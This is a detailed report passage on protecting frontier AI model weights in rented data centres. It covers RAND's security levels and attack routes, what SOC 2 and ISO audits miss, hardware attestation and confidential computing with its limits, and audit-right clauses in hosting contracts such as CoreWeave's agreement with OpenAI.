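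RAND's attacker classes may also be going out of date, because they measure an operation by its staff and budget. Nevo, the RAND report's first author, expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will strengthen attackers with few resources. If this is right, a skilled individual with $10,000 might soon manage what RAND expected of a criminal syndicate, and a host whose security was adequate against opportunists in 2024 would need SL3 measures to remain so.

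### Attack routes and ordinary tests

RAND lists 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, finding a forgotten copy, entering the building, tampering with suppliers' products and recruiting employees. For each route, experts estimated the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Success meant making real progress towards the weights, not necessarily stealing them.

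The experts gave the most capable attackers in the criminal and insider class a 60–80% chance of successfully bribing staff, and top-priority state operations more than 80%. They rated placing a spy among job applicants as harder, giving criminals at most a 20% chance, standard state operations 40–60%, and top-priority ones more than 80%. These figures are rounded opinions rather than measured rates, but they suggest that a developer should consider the host's staff as much as its software.

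The table compares six routes that matter in a rented cluster with the usual content of a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 examination.

| Route | What the auditor normally tests | What the auditor normally leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Background checks, training, approval of access, removal of leavers' accounts | Whether a bribed administrator could act alone, and whether a supervisor would notice |
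| Firmware and management controllers | The equipment inventory, the patching schedule, who may log in to administrative systems | Whether the firmware on a given server is genuine, and whether the host reinstalls it between tenants |
| Isolation between tenants | Network diagrams, firewall settings, the record of a penetration test | Whether a hostile tenant could break out, unless the penetration testers tried it from a tenant's account |
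| Accelerator network | Encryption of data that crosses public networks | Encryption and separation of the links between AI chips |
| Physical access | Badge records, visitor logs, cameras, reviews of who may enter | Searches for planted devices, trial break-ins, and often the whole building if the landlord runs it |
| Supply chain | Reviews of suppliers and their attestation reports | Tampering before delivery, and undiscovered flaws in suppliers' products |

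These are habits rather than rules. If a host writes a control requiring it to reinstall firmware between tenants, its SOC 2 auditor will test it. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor might not ask about management controllers if the host never listed them as a risk.

A management controller is a small computer inside a server that lets the host restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. It keeps running when the rest of the server is off, and it works beneath the operating system that the developer installs. Suppose a tenant rents a server, puts malicious firmware on the controller and ends the rental. The host erases the disks and records the erasure, and its auditor checks 25 such records and finds them all in order. The next tenant gets the server with the malicious firmware still on its controller. The attacker could use it to start the server with a tampered operating system that copies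 the model weights as they load.

The servers in the new building have had no earlier tenants, so any tampering would have to have happened at the factory, in delivery or during installation. For SL4, RAND wants an audit of the source code in all the hardware, which a typical host's auditor does not do. RAND describes network cards and graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips) as a particularly large gap.

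The accelerator network joins the AI chips with very fast links. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so parts of the weights, or the results of calculations with them, pass over these links, commonly without encryption. An auditor who checks encryption where data leaves the building may never examine these links. If one developer rents the whole cluster, no neighbouring tenant can listen in, but a technician with access to the switches still could.

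Sharing a chip can also expose one tenant's data to another. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's memory. Correct firewall settings would not have prevented this.

RAND describes how robbers broke into a Chicago data centre, incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. An auditor can't judge a host's defences against such a break-in from the visitor log, which only covers people who sign in.

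RAND recommends attacking the system as well as inspecting it. At SL3, it asks for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and an employee's login to imitate an insider. At SL4, it adds software inside the protected area that continually tries to send data out. One expert told RAND that classified networks that run such tests had about 300 unintended communication events a year, even though these networks are supposed to have no internet connection. An auditor who spent one afternoon checking such a network's settings could easily find nothing wrong.

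RAND also notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. A host may therefore honestly disclose no incidents in its system description and still have an intruder.

### Microsoft's "digital escorts"

Sometimes a control works exactly as described but gives little protection. The Online News Association's *Zero Trust* summarises a ProPublica investigation into Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain US Defense Department systems. American citizens with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervised the engineers. ProPublica reporter Renee Dudley found that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to understand what the engineers were doing. The arrangement had existed for nearly a decade when she exposed it in 2025. The summary describes an opportunity for espionage but does not report that any engineers stole data.

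A host could truthfully describe such an arrangement as "Cleared staff escort all maintenance by uncleared personnel." Its auditor could sample 25 maintenance sessions, find an escort's name in every log and record no exceptions. A reader of the audit report would not learn that the engineers worked from China, or that an escort might not recognise a malicious command.

The auditor also has to judge whether a control is suitably designed, so a careful auditor might ask how much the escorts understood of the work they supervised. But if the host had promised only that a cleared person would supervise the work, a poorly qualified escort might satisfy that promise.

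Government vetting did not reliably catch the problem either. In 2026, Dudley examined how the government had missed the risk for so long and concluded that FedRAMP was weak and that officials had deferred to Microsoft despite serious concerns about its products. FedRAMP's newer automated checks might not have helped, because software cannot easily tell whether an escort understood a session.

The developer in the example should therefore ask who, including the equipment makers' support staff, can send commands to its servers' management controllers. It should also ask which countries those people work from, who watches them, and whether the watcher could recognise a harmful command and stop it in time.

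### Later changes and the developer's own work

Even good controls can lapse after the report period. Between June and October, the host hired staff for the new building, brought in contractors and connected 4,000 servers. A technician who opens a firewall port to install the cluster may forget to close it. For SL3, RAND asks the developer to keep a protected reference copy of all software relevant to the weights' security and frequently compare the running copies with it. These comparisons should reveal an unauthorised change much sooner than the next annual report would.

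On bare metal, the developer has to do much of this work itself. For example, RAND's access limits at SL3 allow no more than 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, no more than 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 to copy them. The experts disagreed about how low such numbers need to be. The host cannot enforce any such limit, because the developer decides which of its employees have accounts.

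Forgotten copies of the model are another risk the host can do little about. A researcher might save an unfinished version to a shared folder while debugging and leave it there without the usual protections. RAND's experts thought both classes of state operation would have a better than 80% chance of exploiting extra, less secure copies at an average company. The host's auditor would have no reason to look for such a file, and its presence would not make the SOC 2 report wrong.

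### Criteria written for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a general catalogue of security controls for clouds and an extended version for AI, the AI Controls Matrix. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) sets out how auditors should examine a cloud that hosts AI systems. The guidelines are meant to cover subjects including infrastructure security, isolation between tenants and the supply chain, so they overlap with several gaps in the table above.

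Much of the guidance comes from the general catalogue, and the six controls on auditing have the same instructions for AI as for any other cloud service. One of these controls is still useful for the leased cluster because it calls for independent assessments in response to significant changes as well as on a schedule. A developer could ask its host to follow this control and to treat the opening of a building as a significant change.

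The additions on software are more specific. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to examine how a host vets the containers, models and functions it offers customers, how quickly it repairs flaws, and how it warns customers about them. These checks would have been relevant to the flaw Wiz found in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, because a customer's safety depended partly on how fast the host installed the fix.

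Other additions do little for a bare-metal customer. Auditors are to check that a host filters malicious prompts and unsafe answers, which makes sense if the host runs the model. In the leased cluster, the developer runs it, and the host should not be reading the prompts. Some tests are also easy to satisfy with documentation alone. For example, if a host's development process does not analyse AI-specific threats, the auditor is to consider whether the host has documented a reason and an alternative. An undemanding auditor might accept a weak but well-written reason.

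ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. It sets requirements for a management system for developing or using AI responsibly. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and manage matters such as data quality and human oversight.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the host adds little assurance that model weights are safe on rented machines. The standard mainly concerns how well an organisation governs its AI, and a bare-metal host may have hardly any AI of its own, so its certificate might cover a customer-support chatbot. The standard is a better fit for a managed model service, because the host helps run the model, but the developer would still need separate evidence about physical access, firmware and administrators.

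### Work on stricter standards

RAND's levels concern only theft, and its catalogue leaves out attacks such as poisoning a model's training data. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary security standards for frontier developers, covering tampering as well as theft. The standards would address the origin of training data, approval of sensitive actions by more than one person, and checks that the weights in use are the ones the developer released.

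Checking that the model weights have not been altered is fairly simple. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the approved weights, and the computer that loads the weights recalculates it. In practice, any change to the file changes the fingerprint. This would detect an attacker's changes to the weights in the host's storage, but not corrupted training data, because the developer would then have taken the fingerprint of a model that was already compromised.

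The most detailed work on SL5 comes from a non-profit task force founded in March 2025, with about 100 technical participants from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft of its standard. The draft covers integrity and availability as well as theft, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as building construction and chip design. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, plans a roadmap for getting there.

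Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connections. A physical limit would restrict how much data could leave an enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. These restrictions could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The building would follow US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding to stop radio signals from leaking out.

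The draft addresses several weaknesses of ordinary attestations. Only people who had passed the strictest vetting could enter the protected area without an escort, and only in pairs. Suppliers would have to pass security requirements on to their own subcontractors, which would help with the chain from cloud provider to landlord to guards. The links between AI chips would carry encrypted data. The task force is not sure that private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help, or that anyone can reliably detect malicious training data.

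The cluster in the leased building could not meet this standard while it serves the public, because the proposed network is only for developing and training models and using them internally. The task force mainly wants to protect the use of frontier models to automate the developer's own research, which it expects to provide much of their value. Converting the cluster later would also be difficult, since the landlord would have to agree to major construction work in a building already full of servers.

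The draft also doesn't require an outsider to approve the building. In the government rules it adapts, a government official accredits the room. Thiergart and colleagues give that job to the organisation's own chief security officer or the manager responsible for the site's security. Unless the developer also brought in an independent assessor, only the organisation itself would have assessed a building designed to resist the world's most capable spies.

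## Hardware attestation as a separate kind of evidence

In data-centre security, "attestation" can mean an accountant's opinion about a past period, as in a SOC 2 report, or a chip's signed statement about the code it is running now, which is called hardware attestation. A host may use both meanings in the same sales brochure.

Audits and hardware attestation have different weaknesses. An auditor can ask about hiring, locks and training as well as machines, but checks only a sample of past records. A chip's attestation may be seconds old and applies to one particular machine, so the developer doesn't have to assume that a new data center resembles one audited earlier. However, the attestation covers only the code that the system was set up to measure, and it doesn't show who had physical access to the server.

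### How the check works

Hardware attestation starts with a device that has a unique pair of cryptographic keys built in and a certificate from its maker authenticating them (Trusted Computing Group, *Attestation in the age of AI*, 2026). The private key signs statements, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia burns such a key into each H100 chip at the factory, and that only one security processor inside the chip can use it. The chip signs its statements with another key, which it derives from the built-in ones.

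As the machine starts, it measures its firmware and software, meaning that it calculates and records a short fingerprint of each piece of code. The signed statement contains these fingerprints and a random number just sent by the verifier, a program that the developer, or a company it trusts, runs elsewhere. The random number prevents an attacker from passing off an old statement as a new one. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones.

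A match is much more useful if the machine can also keep data secret. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing addresses this by running the calculation in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of a TEE: even the operating system cannot read its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed statement of the code it is running.

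Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs) can provide all this only when they work with a central processor (CPU) that has its own TEE, such as a recent server processor from Intel or AMD. A developer therefore needs valid statements from both the CPU and the GPUs.

### Encrypted weights that the host cannot open

Suppose a developer has a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and rents a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. It encrypts the weights on its own premises, uploads the encrypted file to the host's storage, and keeps the decryption key on a machine it controls, called the key service. The host's staff can copy the one-terabyte file but cannot use it. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the server would get the key roughly as follows:

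1. The server starts a TEE containing a small loading program that the developer has approved. The program generates a new pair of keys.
2. The CPU signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint and its new public key. The GPUs sign statements about their own firmware and settings.
3. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved ones.
4. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program inside the TEE can open that message.
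5. The program decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes much the same exchange, except that a separate service evaluates the statements and can forward them to the chip makers for checking.

If a technician alters the loading program to save a copy of the weights, the program's fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key. The check would also help in the earlier example of a malicious management controller that a previous tenant left behind. If the controller tampers with the operating system inside the TEE, the fingerprint no longer matches, and if it tampers with the one outside, that system still cannot read the weights.

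The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key service runs. The host's own key service is the most convenient choice because it may already be able to recognise a TEE. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights itself. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also edit the rules. A developer that runs its own key service avoids depending on the host but has to build and secure the service, which is difficult. The third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's SL4 and SL5 in effect require this.

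### What the Anthropic paper assumes and excludes

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls the host's operating system, network and storage, which are all outside the TEE. They trust the hardware more, since their design works only if the measurements are correct and nobody has stolen the keys that sign the attestation statements. They make the host responsible for guaranteeing both, so the developer still needs some reason to believe the host.

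The loading program also has to be trustworthy, because it handles the decrypted weights. The paper recommends that every party be able to read the program's source code, compile it independently, and confirm that they get the same file, in case someone added code during the build.

The paper covers only inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer requests. It excludes training and the security of the links between AI chips. These are large exclusions for a frontier developer, whose weights exist on thousands of training servers for months before there is a finished model to encrypt. The paper also warns that a badly protected backup could defeat the whole scheme. It describes a reference design, so it is not evidence of how Anthropic serves Claude.

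### Performance and scale

Developers would be reluctant to use TEEs if the protection made models much slower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one eight-GPU server with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed. Training usually lost 10–13%, though one low-precision run took 24% longer. The slowdown rose to 30–40% with software not adapted to the protection. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, but Nvidia also claims that protected inference can reach 98% of normal speed. Neither result shows that the protection would stop an attacker, which Asad and Grunseid explicitly assumed.

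Scale is a bigger problem than speed. On this generation of chips, the protection covers at most eight GPUs together. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, so the model in the example fits at one byte per weight but not at two. Training a frontier model takes far more chips, and the protection blocks the direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory that normally keep servers synchronized. The data has to take a slower route through the CPUs, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much slower. With eight GPUs per server, the 4,000-server cluster described earlier would be 4,000 separately protected groups of GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection across a whole rack with its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which would help, but a training run fills many racks.

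### The Attestable Audits prototype

A TEE can also prove that a particular model was given a particular test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a model's owner and an auditor who do not trust each other. The owner sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement tying the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log, and a later user can check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

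The researchers tried this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

| | TEE on a CPU | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
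| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) would take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. At the prices in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the extra cost over GPU inference as 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU.

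Most of this gap comes from using a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to cut the overhead to perhaps five times, and the later B200 results suggest it could be lower still. The more lasting limitation is that the signed statement proves which test the auditor ran, not whether the test was good. The prototype also requires everyone to trust Amazon, which both designed the protection and hosted the machine. A developer worried about Amazon would gain more from a TEE whose chips came from another company.

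### What hosts offer in late 2026

The large clouds already sell some of this. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains how customers can check a GPU's attestation on their own rented machine or through Nvidia's verification service. Amazon designed Nitro so that its staff have no access to customers' data, and put that guarantee in its service terms. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such a claim hard to check, and Amazon's customers rely partly on a review by the security company NCC Group.

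CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, announced a "Zero Trust AI Framework" on 21 October 2026. In the release, CoreWeave describes some services as available and says it intends to provide another.

| CoreWeave's name | What it means | Status in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Key Access | Customers keep the keys to their stored data in their own key system | Available |
| Zero Node Access | CoreWeave's staff may enter a customer's servers only for a job the customer has authorised | Available |
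| Zero Trust Infrastructure | Hardware attestation of servers, which a key service can demand before it releases a key | Available |
| Zero In-Use Access | TEEs covering CPUs, GPUs and the links between them | Intended, starting with selected bare-metal servers |
| Zero Model Data | CoreWeave does not train its own models on customers' data or weights | A promise about conduct |
| Zero Trust Network Encryption | Encryption of traffic on CoreWeave's backbone | Available |

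The TEE protection that CoreWeave plans to add matters most for weights in use. Without a TEE, a customer can refuse to release the key until a server proves that it started with the right firmware. But once the server has the key, the weights sit unencrypted in its memory, where somebody with enough access could read them. CoreWeave expects to receive the Nvidia HGX Rubin NVL8 servers in the last quarter of 2026, but it gave no date for turning on the protection.

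A developer should also ask which chips the available hardware attestation covers. CoreWeave said in an earlier, undated post that it was still developing a system to verify GPUs, CPUs and network processors together, and its October announcement refers only to "infrastructure". The framework's fifth layer is a provider's promise about its own behavior, although CoreWeave's head of product said that security "cannot rest on" such promises.

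Customers may also struggle to use what hosts offer. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84% of respondents had difficulty validating hardware attestation.

### What can still go wrong

Hardware attestation moves much of the developer's trust from the host to the chip maker. Nvidia designs the GPU, certifies its key, signs its firmware, publishes the expected fingerprints and runs a service that checks them. Using a different verifier may not provide an independent check, because Intel's verification service passes GPU statements to Nvidia's service and relies on the result. Outsiders cannot easily inspect the design. Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of it from patents and traffic between components, and could not determine which of two processors in the chip creates the signed statements. If somebody stole the signing keys, they could forge statements that look genuine.

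Even an accurate statement shows only that the expected code loaded. If that code has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it while every fingerprint still matches. The developer then has to fix the program and take the old version off the approved list, or an attacker could start that version and receive the key. The earliest code to run is a special problem because it helps record the measurements. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, documentation for an open-source verification tool, explains that a server's security chip cannot by itself ensure that the start-up log is accurate, so the user has to trust the firmware that writes it.

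Physical access is the most serious known weakness for a developer whose servers are in someone else's building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which they used physical access to a server to extract secret keys from TEEs on current processors. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also broke the GPU attestation that depends on those TEEs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's protection is still not meant to stop attacks of this type. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no mitigation, and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

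Intel and AMD's decision not to defend against physical attacks is defensible as a product specification, but it creates a problem for frontier developers. For SL4, RAND wants a TEE that includes protection against physical attacks. The technician or landlord's guard whom the developer most wants to exclude may have the access needed to carry out such attacks. The fingerprints also don't show which building the server is in.

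Hardware attestation helps protect a model against copying and alteration, but not interruption. Nvidia acknowledges that the host can still switch off the server or refuse to start the job. Nvidia also says that a TEE does not cover flaws in the application or the security of networks and storage outside the TEE.

### Questions for the hardware and questions for people

A developer that uses hardware attestation can drop or narrow some of the questions it would otherwise put to an auditor.

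| Audit question | What hardware attestation can show | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the server running approved software? | Whether the measured code matched when it loaded | Whether the code is safe, and whether anyone has broken into it since |
| Did the last tenant leave anything behind? | Whether the measured firmware is genuine | Any component that the machine does not measure |
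| Can the host's administrators read the weights? | Whether a TEE was active when the server received the key | Who controls the key service |
| Who can touch the server? | Nothing | Badge records, searches and the landlord's guards |
| Is every copy of the weights encrypted? | Nothing about copies elsewhere | Backups, training servers and researchers' folders |
| Will the service keep running? | Nothing | Power, spare capacity and the host's obligations |

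For the first three questions, hardware attestation is clearly better than sampling, because the key service checks every server that requests the key. The auditor's time is therefore better spent on the key service. The auditor could start a server with an altered program to confirm that it gets no key, and compare the approved fingerprints with the developer's release records.

Physical security, by contrast, needs at least as much attention as before, because someone who can tamper with the server may be able to defeat the encryption. The auditor should also find out who can edit the list of approved fingerprints. One dishonest employee with that permission could approve a program that copies the weights, and every signature would still be valid.

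These questions remain when a customer buys a key service from a specialist. Fortanix (2026) sells software that releases keys only after hardware attestation, but its customers still rely partly on an accountant's opinion, because the company advertises a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as proof of its own security.

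## Audit rights in hosting contracts

Hardware attestation does not cover the host's people or premises. To check those, a developer has to examine records or send someone to the site, and it can insist on this only if the contract gives it an audit right. An audit right allows the developer to examine the host's controls, records or premises, directly or through an agreed auditor.

Some of the rights that contracts call audit rights do not meet this definition. A developer that receives the host's SOC 2 report learns what another auditor examined, within a scope the host chose. A right to ask questions is a borderline case, because the host may answer with a self-assessment, such as a statement that it reinstalls firmware between tenants, or with a record the developer can examine, such as the reinstallation log.

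### Forms of audit right

The table lists the forms roughly from weak to strong and applies each one to the earlier example of a tenant who leaves malicious firmware on a server's management controller.

| Form | Who decides what to examine | What the next tenant could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | The host and its auditor | Whether an auditor tested a control on reinstalling firmware, if the host has one |
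| Asking questions | The customer, as far as the host will answer | The host's account of its procedure, perhaps with a log |
| Pooled audit | A group of customers | Whether the host followed the procedure on a sample of servers |
| Customer's own auditor | The customer | Whether the records for its own servers are complete |
| On-site inspection | The customer | Whether technicians do what the records claim |
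| Security testing | The customer | Whether altered firmware survives the host's cleaning |
| Access for regulators | The regulator | Possibly nothing, because the regulator may keep its findings private |

The order is approximate. A remote tester may learn more about the isolation between tenants than a visitor to the data hall, but will learn nothing about the guards. Regulator access comes last because a host can't easily refuse or narrow it, although the customer may get little from it directly.

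A pooled audit is a single audit of a host on behalf of several customers. European banks and insurers formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group for this purpose, and it has audited AWS and Google Cloud. The customers share the cost, choose the questions themselves and can afford better specialists. OpenAI and Meta both rent from CoreWeave, so they could in principle pool an audit of the operations that serve them both, such as CoreWeave's hiring and management network. Each would still need its own check of the data halls that hold its weights, and each might hesitate to tell a rival which attacks it fears most.

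### What a full clause has to settle

An audit clause should name the sites, systems and records that the auditor may examine, because a bare promise that "the customer may audit the host" leaves the scope open to dispute. A clause that lists only the host's sites at signing will not cover a building that opens later, such as the newly leased hall with 4,000 servers in the earlier example. If the clause covers only "the service", the host might argue that its management network is an internal system and therefore out of scope.

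Limiting routine audits to one a year is reasonable, but the limit should not apply after a break-in. A complete clause therefore lists the events that allow an extra audit, such as a security incident, a qualified opinion from the host's own auditor or a move to a new site.

Advance notice of an audit gives the host time to arrange escorts and hide other tenants' information, but it also lets a careless host correct lapses before the auditor arrives. Those corrections matter little for evidence that is hard to produce quickly, such as a year of door logs, but they can make a check on whether guards search people on the way out unreliable. One solution is to require a month's notice for a full audit and a day or two for a visit to the developer's own data hall.

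Hosts usually want a veto over the choice of auditor so that they can keep competitors out of their facilities. A veto without stated grounds would let the host reject any auditor capable of finding a problem. Similarly, a host that can set any fee can make audits too expensive for the developer. A common compromise is for the developer to pay unless the audit finds a serious breach. Confidentiality terms should protect the host's secrets without stopping the developer from showing the findings to its regulator.

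Many AI hosts rent their buildings, so a full audit clause also needs a flow-down, which requires the host to impose the same duties on its subcontractors, including the landlord. If the landlord hasn't agreed to audits, it can turn away the developer's auditor even if the host has.

Finally, the clause needs deadlines for repairs and a right to check that the repairs were made. Otherwise, the developer may pay for an audit whose findings the host is free to ignore.

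### GDPR and DORA

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an audit clause in many hosting contracts. Article 28 applies when one organisation, the processor, handles personal data on behalf of another, the controller. The contract must oblige the processor to provide all the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and to allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints. A processor that brings in another processor must pass on the same data protection duties.

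Article 28 of the GDPR will normally cover a host that stores users' conversations for a developer. But it applies only to personal data, which may not include model weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so whether Article 28 covers the weights may depend on the model.

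A server that answers the public holds both the weights and the conversations, so an audit of its locks and administrators helps to protect both. But Article 28 would be a weak basis for demanding proof of a measure that protects only the weights, such as RAND's limit on outgoing data. The article also leaves open who pays for an audit, how often the customer may audit and how much notice it must give, and hosts have set these terms in their own favour.

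The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, is more demanding. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm's contract must give "unrestricted" rights of access, inspection and audit to the firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. Supplementary rules allow firms to use pooled audits and suppliers' reports, but firms cannot rely on those reports alone indefinitely.

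DORA does not cover an ordinary contract between a developer and a host, because neither is a financial firm, but it can affect the host indirectly. If a bank relies on Anthropic's Claude to detect fraud and treats that as a critical function, Anthropic becomes the bank's supplier and the cloud that runs Claude becomes a subcontractor. DORA's subcontracting rules would then require the bank to secure audit rights over the cloud too, so the bank could have a stronger right to inspect the host than the developer has.

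DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee the technology suppliers they designate as most important. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but no specialist AI cloud such as CoreWeave. The authority responsible for a supplier can demand information, inspect its premises and make recommendations. If the supplier obstructs it, the authority can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. No customer has comparable leverage, but the authorities' task is to keep the financial system running, and they have no particular reason to look for weaknesses that would let a spy copy an AI model.

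### The large clouds' standard terms

Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* gives customers an audit right that most will use only to read reports. Google agrees to keep an ISO 27001 certificate and to obtain SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports based on an audit at least every 12 months. A customer "may conduct an audit" by reviewing these documents, but Google allows an audit with inspections only "if required under Applicable Privacy Law".

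A customer that qualifies for an inspection must agree the start date, scope, duration and security arrangements with Google in advance. Google may charge a fee based on its reasonable costs, and it may reject an auditor that it reasonably considers unqualified, not independent or a competitor. The customer must then find another auditor or do the audit itself. If Google rejected an AI developer's auditor as a competitor, the developer could therefore send its own employees, even though they also work for a competitor.

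The addendum gives the customer no right to inspect for weights that contain no personal data. The customer also agrees that Google's security measures are appropriate to the risk to the customer's data, which would make it harder to complain later that they were too weak for a frontier model. A customer as large as Anthropic may well have negotiated better terms.

AWS gives customers a copy of its audit report if they ask in writing and a confidentiality agreement is in place, according to a clause that Law Insider, a database of contract wording, found in 14 contracts. itemis, a German software company, says AWS asks customers to use any audit or inspection right in the way AWS prefers, which is for AWS to arrange its own audit at least once a year and give the customer the report. itemis thinks AWS does not want customers in its data centres.

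A customer that wants a different audit arrangement has to ask AWS to change it. Under AWS's (2021) version of the addendum, AWS must consent in writing to any instructions beyond the agreed ones, including any extra fee, and the customer may terminate the contract if AWS declines. Termination is a reasonable remedy for a small business that could move elsewhere in a month, but not for a developer that has ordered a decade of computing.

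Microsoft's standard data protection addendum has long required customers to rely first on Microsoft's audit reports and other compliance information. If these cannot reasonably satisfy a customer's audit rights under privacy law, the customer can ask for further auditing, but the two sides must first agree on the scope, timing and fees.

Smaller hosts use similar forms. Under CoreWeave's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), a customer can ask for certifications, summaries of audit reports and, at most once a year, written answers to security questionnaires. The audit section gives customers no right to visit, and the addendum covers only personal data.

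CoreWeave attaches the EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad and agrees that they prevail if they conflict with its own terms. The clauses let the customer audit the processing of such data, or appoint an independent auditor, at reasonable intervals or when there are signs of a breach. The audit may include an inspection of the premises. A customer that sends European users' conversations to CoreWeave in the United States under these clauses therefore has a right to inspect that CoreWeave's own section on audits does not grant.

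### CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI

US securities law requires listed companies to publish some of their most important contracts, so outsiders can read parts of two hosting agreements with AI developers. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers bare-metal servers. Sam Altman signed it for OpenAI on 7 May 2025, and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, signed the next day.

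The contract requires CoreWeave to meet what it calls the Security Standards. CoreWeave's safeguards must be at least as rigorous as those it uses for its own and other customers' data, and it must meet the minimum standards in an exhibit. It must also keep up with the industry standards for similar cloud services issued by a recognised organisation, such as "SOC2, ISO".

The reference to industry standards sets a minimum that should rise as those standards do, but it is imprecise because each host writes its own controls for a SOC 2 report. The wording also does not clearly oblige CoreWeave to obtain a SOC 2 report or give OpenAI a copy. Because the comparison is with other commercial clouds, CoreWeave could meet the requirement even if the whole industry were unprepared for a state attacker.

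If OpenAI asks for stricter security, such as a rule that nobody may enter its data halls alone, CoreWeave treats this as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave must agree unless the request is technologically or commercially impracticable, and it may charge its costs plus a margin. The two sides must first sign an order form. If CoreWeave refuses and OpenAI disagrees, they must meet within 10 days to look for an alternative.

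This arrangement is sensible in some ways, because the developer that wants unusual protection pays for it and the host profits from providing it. But OpenAI cannot impose the change on its own. Both sides must accept the order form, and negotiations over money could delay an urgent measure for months.

OpenAI's right to information rests on one sentence, which requires CoreWeave to provide "information about the Security Standards CoreWeave employs" on reasonable prior request. CoreWeave could satisfy a narrow reading with a list of standards and a description of its controls, but a broader reading would also require evidence that the controls work. The contract sets no yearly limit on requests, which improves on CoreWeave's public form.

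More unusually, the contract sets rules for OpenAI probing, scanning or trying to break into CoreWeave's systems, and refers to OpenAI's "right to conduct Customer Security Testing". No sentence in the published body expressly grants that right, but CoreWeave would struggle to argue that it doesn't exist. OpenAI must promptly hand over the results. CoreWeave owns them as confidential information, but the companies share results on equipment built to OpenAI's specifications. OpenAI must also take reasonable care not to cause a security incident, and any resulting outage doesn't count against CoreWeave's service targets.

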